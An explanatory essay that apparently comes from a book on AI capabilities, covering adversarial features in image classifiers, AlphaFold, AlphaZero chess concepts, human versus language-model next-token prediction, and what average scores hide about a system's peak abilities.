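Suppose one feature is +1 for pointed ears and −1 for floppy ones, and it matches the label in 90 percent of images. Its average agreement with the label is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. If a tiny change to the pixels can lower that agreement by at most 0.1, the feature is robust. Another feature, a faint texture, has an average agreement of only 0.3, and a tiny change can lower it by 0.5. The texture helps with ordinary photographs, but anyone who can alter the pixels can make it point to the wrong animal. A classifier trained only for accuracy will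 use both features.

To test their explanation, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier would give it a new, randomly chosen label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained new classifiers on these images alone, then tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
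|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, same new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten kinds of object, so guessing would score 10 percent. A person who studied the randomly labelled images would presumably learn nothing from them, because the labels have almost nothing to do with what the images show. In the last row, every dog might be labelled a cat, so anyone who learned from the visible shapes would get ordinary photographs wrong. The classifiers still did far better than chance, which is strong evidence that they had learned from patterns people can't see.

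Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that there could be other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit useful features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the invisible patterns are linked to things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are as useful as natural features for learning in general.

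Sensitivity to these patterns lets a classifier learn from images that a person would learn nothing from, but it also lets someone fool the classifier with a change that no person would notice.

### More than a person can search

People understand the task of predicting a protein's structure, but the number of possible structures is enormous. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. Biologists therefore usually found the shape by experiment, which could take months or years for a single protein.

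In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is roughly as good as an experimental result. By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. At one structure a day, a biologist would need about 550,000 years to work out that many.

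People have had some success at predicting protein structures. In 2011, players of the online puzzle game Foldit took three weeks to model a protein from a monkey virus well enough for scientists to solve its structure, which researchers had failed to do for more than a decade. In 2021, AlphaFold 2 gave confident predictions for only 58 percent of the amino acids in human proteins.

Later systems do more. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules such as DNA. Boltz-2, from 2025, also estimates how tightly a potential drug will bind to a protein. Both are still specialised programs that could not summarise a newspaper article.

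Chess programs also search far more possibilities than a person can, but some of their skill may be knowledge that people could learn. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; final version 2025) with DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself.

AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for weightings of those numbers that gave a higher total for the line of play AlphaZero chose than for the alternatives. They treated each such weighting as a possible concept and kept only those that contained information missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples.

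In one example, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, planning to retreat it to the square where a grandmaster would have put it immediately. The detour weakened the protection around the opponent's king. In some continuations, AlphaZero could then give up its queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position.

Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, first tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles and tried new puzzles.

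| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each grandmaster had 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the percentages come to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. The fourth grandmaster got only one more right. All four saw AlphaZero's calculations, so there was no comparison group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. In their comments, the grandmasters often mentioned the right move but chose another.

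A grandmaster did not seem to learn at least one of the AlphaZero concepts they studied. The concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost pieces. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed its move in a later one.

A much larger body of evidence, from the board game Go, supports the same conclusion. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021, and found that play improved markedly after programs surpassed people. This was not an experiment, but the timing makes it likely that the programs contributed. People can therefore learn some of what a machine has discovered, even though they can't search as many moves.

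### A skill nobody needed

A small language model can trail people at almost everything else and still beat them at predicting the next word. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to read passages from the internet and guess each token before seeing it. The participants made 18,530 guesses and got 29 percent right on average, while GPT-3 got 56 percent right. GPT-Neo-125M, a much smaller model, also beat every participant.

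A few hours of practice did not help much. Seven people each made more than 500 guesses over about five hours and still scored between 26 and 32 percent. Unfamiliarity with tokens may have held them back, since the gap was much smaller for tokens that were whole words, but small models remained competitive even on those.

The small models predicted text better than people did but wrote far worse, because writing and predicting are different tasks. A predictor has to give a probability to every likely continuation, while a writer needs only one good one.

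Suppose that after "My favourite fruit is the", the next word is "apple" 40 percent of the time, "banana" 30 percent and "mango" 30 percent. One predictor assigns exactly those probabilities. Another gives "apple" 98 percent and the other two 1 percent each. Both would guess "apple" and be right 40 percent of the time.

The first predictor's *perplexity* is about 3 and the second's is about 16. Perplexity measures how badly a predictor's probabilities fit what comes next, and is roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave someone equally unsure. Language models are trained to lower their perplexity, while people almost never need to get such probabilities right.

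Shlegeris and colleagues also tried to estimate human perplexity. Nobody can give probabilities for some 50,000 tokens, so 54 people saw two tokens at a time, one from the real text and one from a small model, and estimated how likely each was to be the real one. People did worse than even small models. This result is less certain than the result for guesses, because people could choose from only 11 probabilities and some found the scoring hard to understand.

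*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have won partly by storing more general knowledge, and that good predictors may still be poor at planning. Knowledge probably explains some of the gap, since no player could know the names and phrases in millions of web pages. The models in the study are now several years old, and current language models do far better at the tasks where those models trailed people, so the mismatch would be less striking today.

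### What an overall score can hide

We can therefore infer little about a system's best performance from its low overall rating. If scores stop at 100, a system with a mean of 28 over ten tasks could still have two perfect scores. If scores have no upper limit, a low mean over few enough tasks still limits how high the best score can be, but a low median does not. A low average is better evidence about a person's best performance, because someone who does badly on most mental tests rarely does brilliantly on another.

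AlphaFold's success with proteins doesn't show that it understands biology in general. Even within one game, strong average performance can hide weaknesses. Go programs had been far better than the best human players for years when, in 2023, the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading program in 14 games out of 15. He used a strategy that researchers had found by training another program to look for flaws. The program let him slowly surround a large group of its stones, a danger that most human players would have noticed.

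Tests based on human skills can also miss abilities altogether. In the example of ten tasks, if people thought to include only nine, the system would score 40 and its 1,000 on the tenth would go unmeasured. Before 2017, nobody would have put "tell a man's retina from a woman's" on a test for AI, because doctors didn't think it was possible. Poplin and colleagues discovered the ability because sex was one of the risk factors for heart disease in their data.

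One way to look for other abilities that people lack is to give AI systems data in which people see no pattern and test whether the systems can predict a recorded fact from it. Researchers need a reliable way to check the prediction, such as medical records for a patient's sex, experiments for a protein's shape, or the rest of the text for the next word. Otherwise, it would be hard to tell such an ability from a strange mistake.

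### Does a peak need a capable user?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that narrow abilities matter only when a more general mind uses them. A program that predicts protein structures doesn't choose which disease to study, and a person who does can use the program as a tool.

The retinal networks support the sceptic's view. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* calls the clinical usefulness of predicting a patient's sex unclear, since a doctor can look it up. But Delavari and colleagues found a use for it in a 2025 study that looked for differences in how diabetes damages men's and women's eyes. They matched 2,967 photographs for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and disease severity, and trained networks to predict the patient's sex.

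The networks relied mostly on the centre of the retina in women, and on the optic disc and outer blood vessels in men. Delavari and colleagues therefore suggest that women may be at greater risk of one complication and men of another. This is only a hypothesis, but it could matter because doctors currently ignore a patient's sex when treating the disease, except during pregnancy. The networks found the pattern, but people had to think of the question, match the patients and interpret the answer.

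AlphaFold also depends on people to choose the proteins and use the predictions, but it has still had large effects. Biologists worldwide use it, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Users who know what to do with a protein structure can benefit from AlphaFold without being able to predict one themselves. An ability that depends on capable users can still matter enormously if there are millions of them.

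Next-word prediction is a harder case for the sceptic. The small models' skill was worth little on its own, but the same training led to broad abilities in larger models, though people had to build those models. Nothing similar has happened with chess programs, so training on a narrow task does not always lead to broad abilities.

A capable user may also be too slow to control a fast machine. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital placed millions of orders by mistake and lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Although the software had no general intelligence, it did the damage before its users could stop it.

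Most of these abilities mattered because a more capable user applied them, as the sceptic says, but that user need not be a person. A language model that can run other programs can also use AlphaFold or a chess engine. If such a model scores 80 on all ten tasks and then uses a specialist system that scores 1,000 for the tenth, its mean rises from 80 to 172, although neither system has improved at any task.
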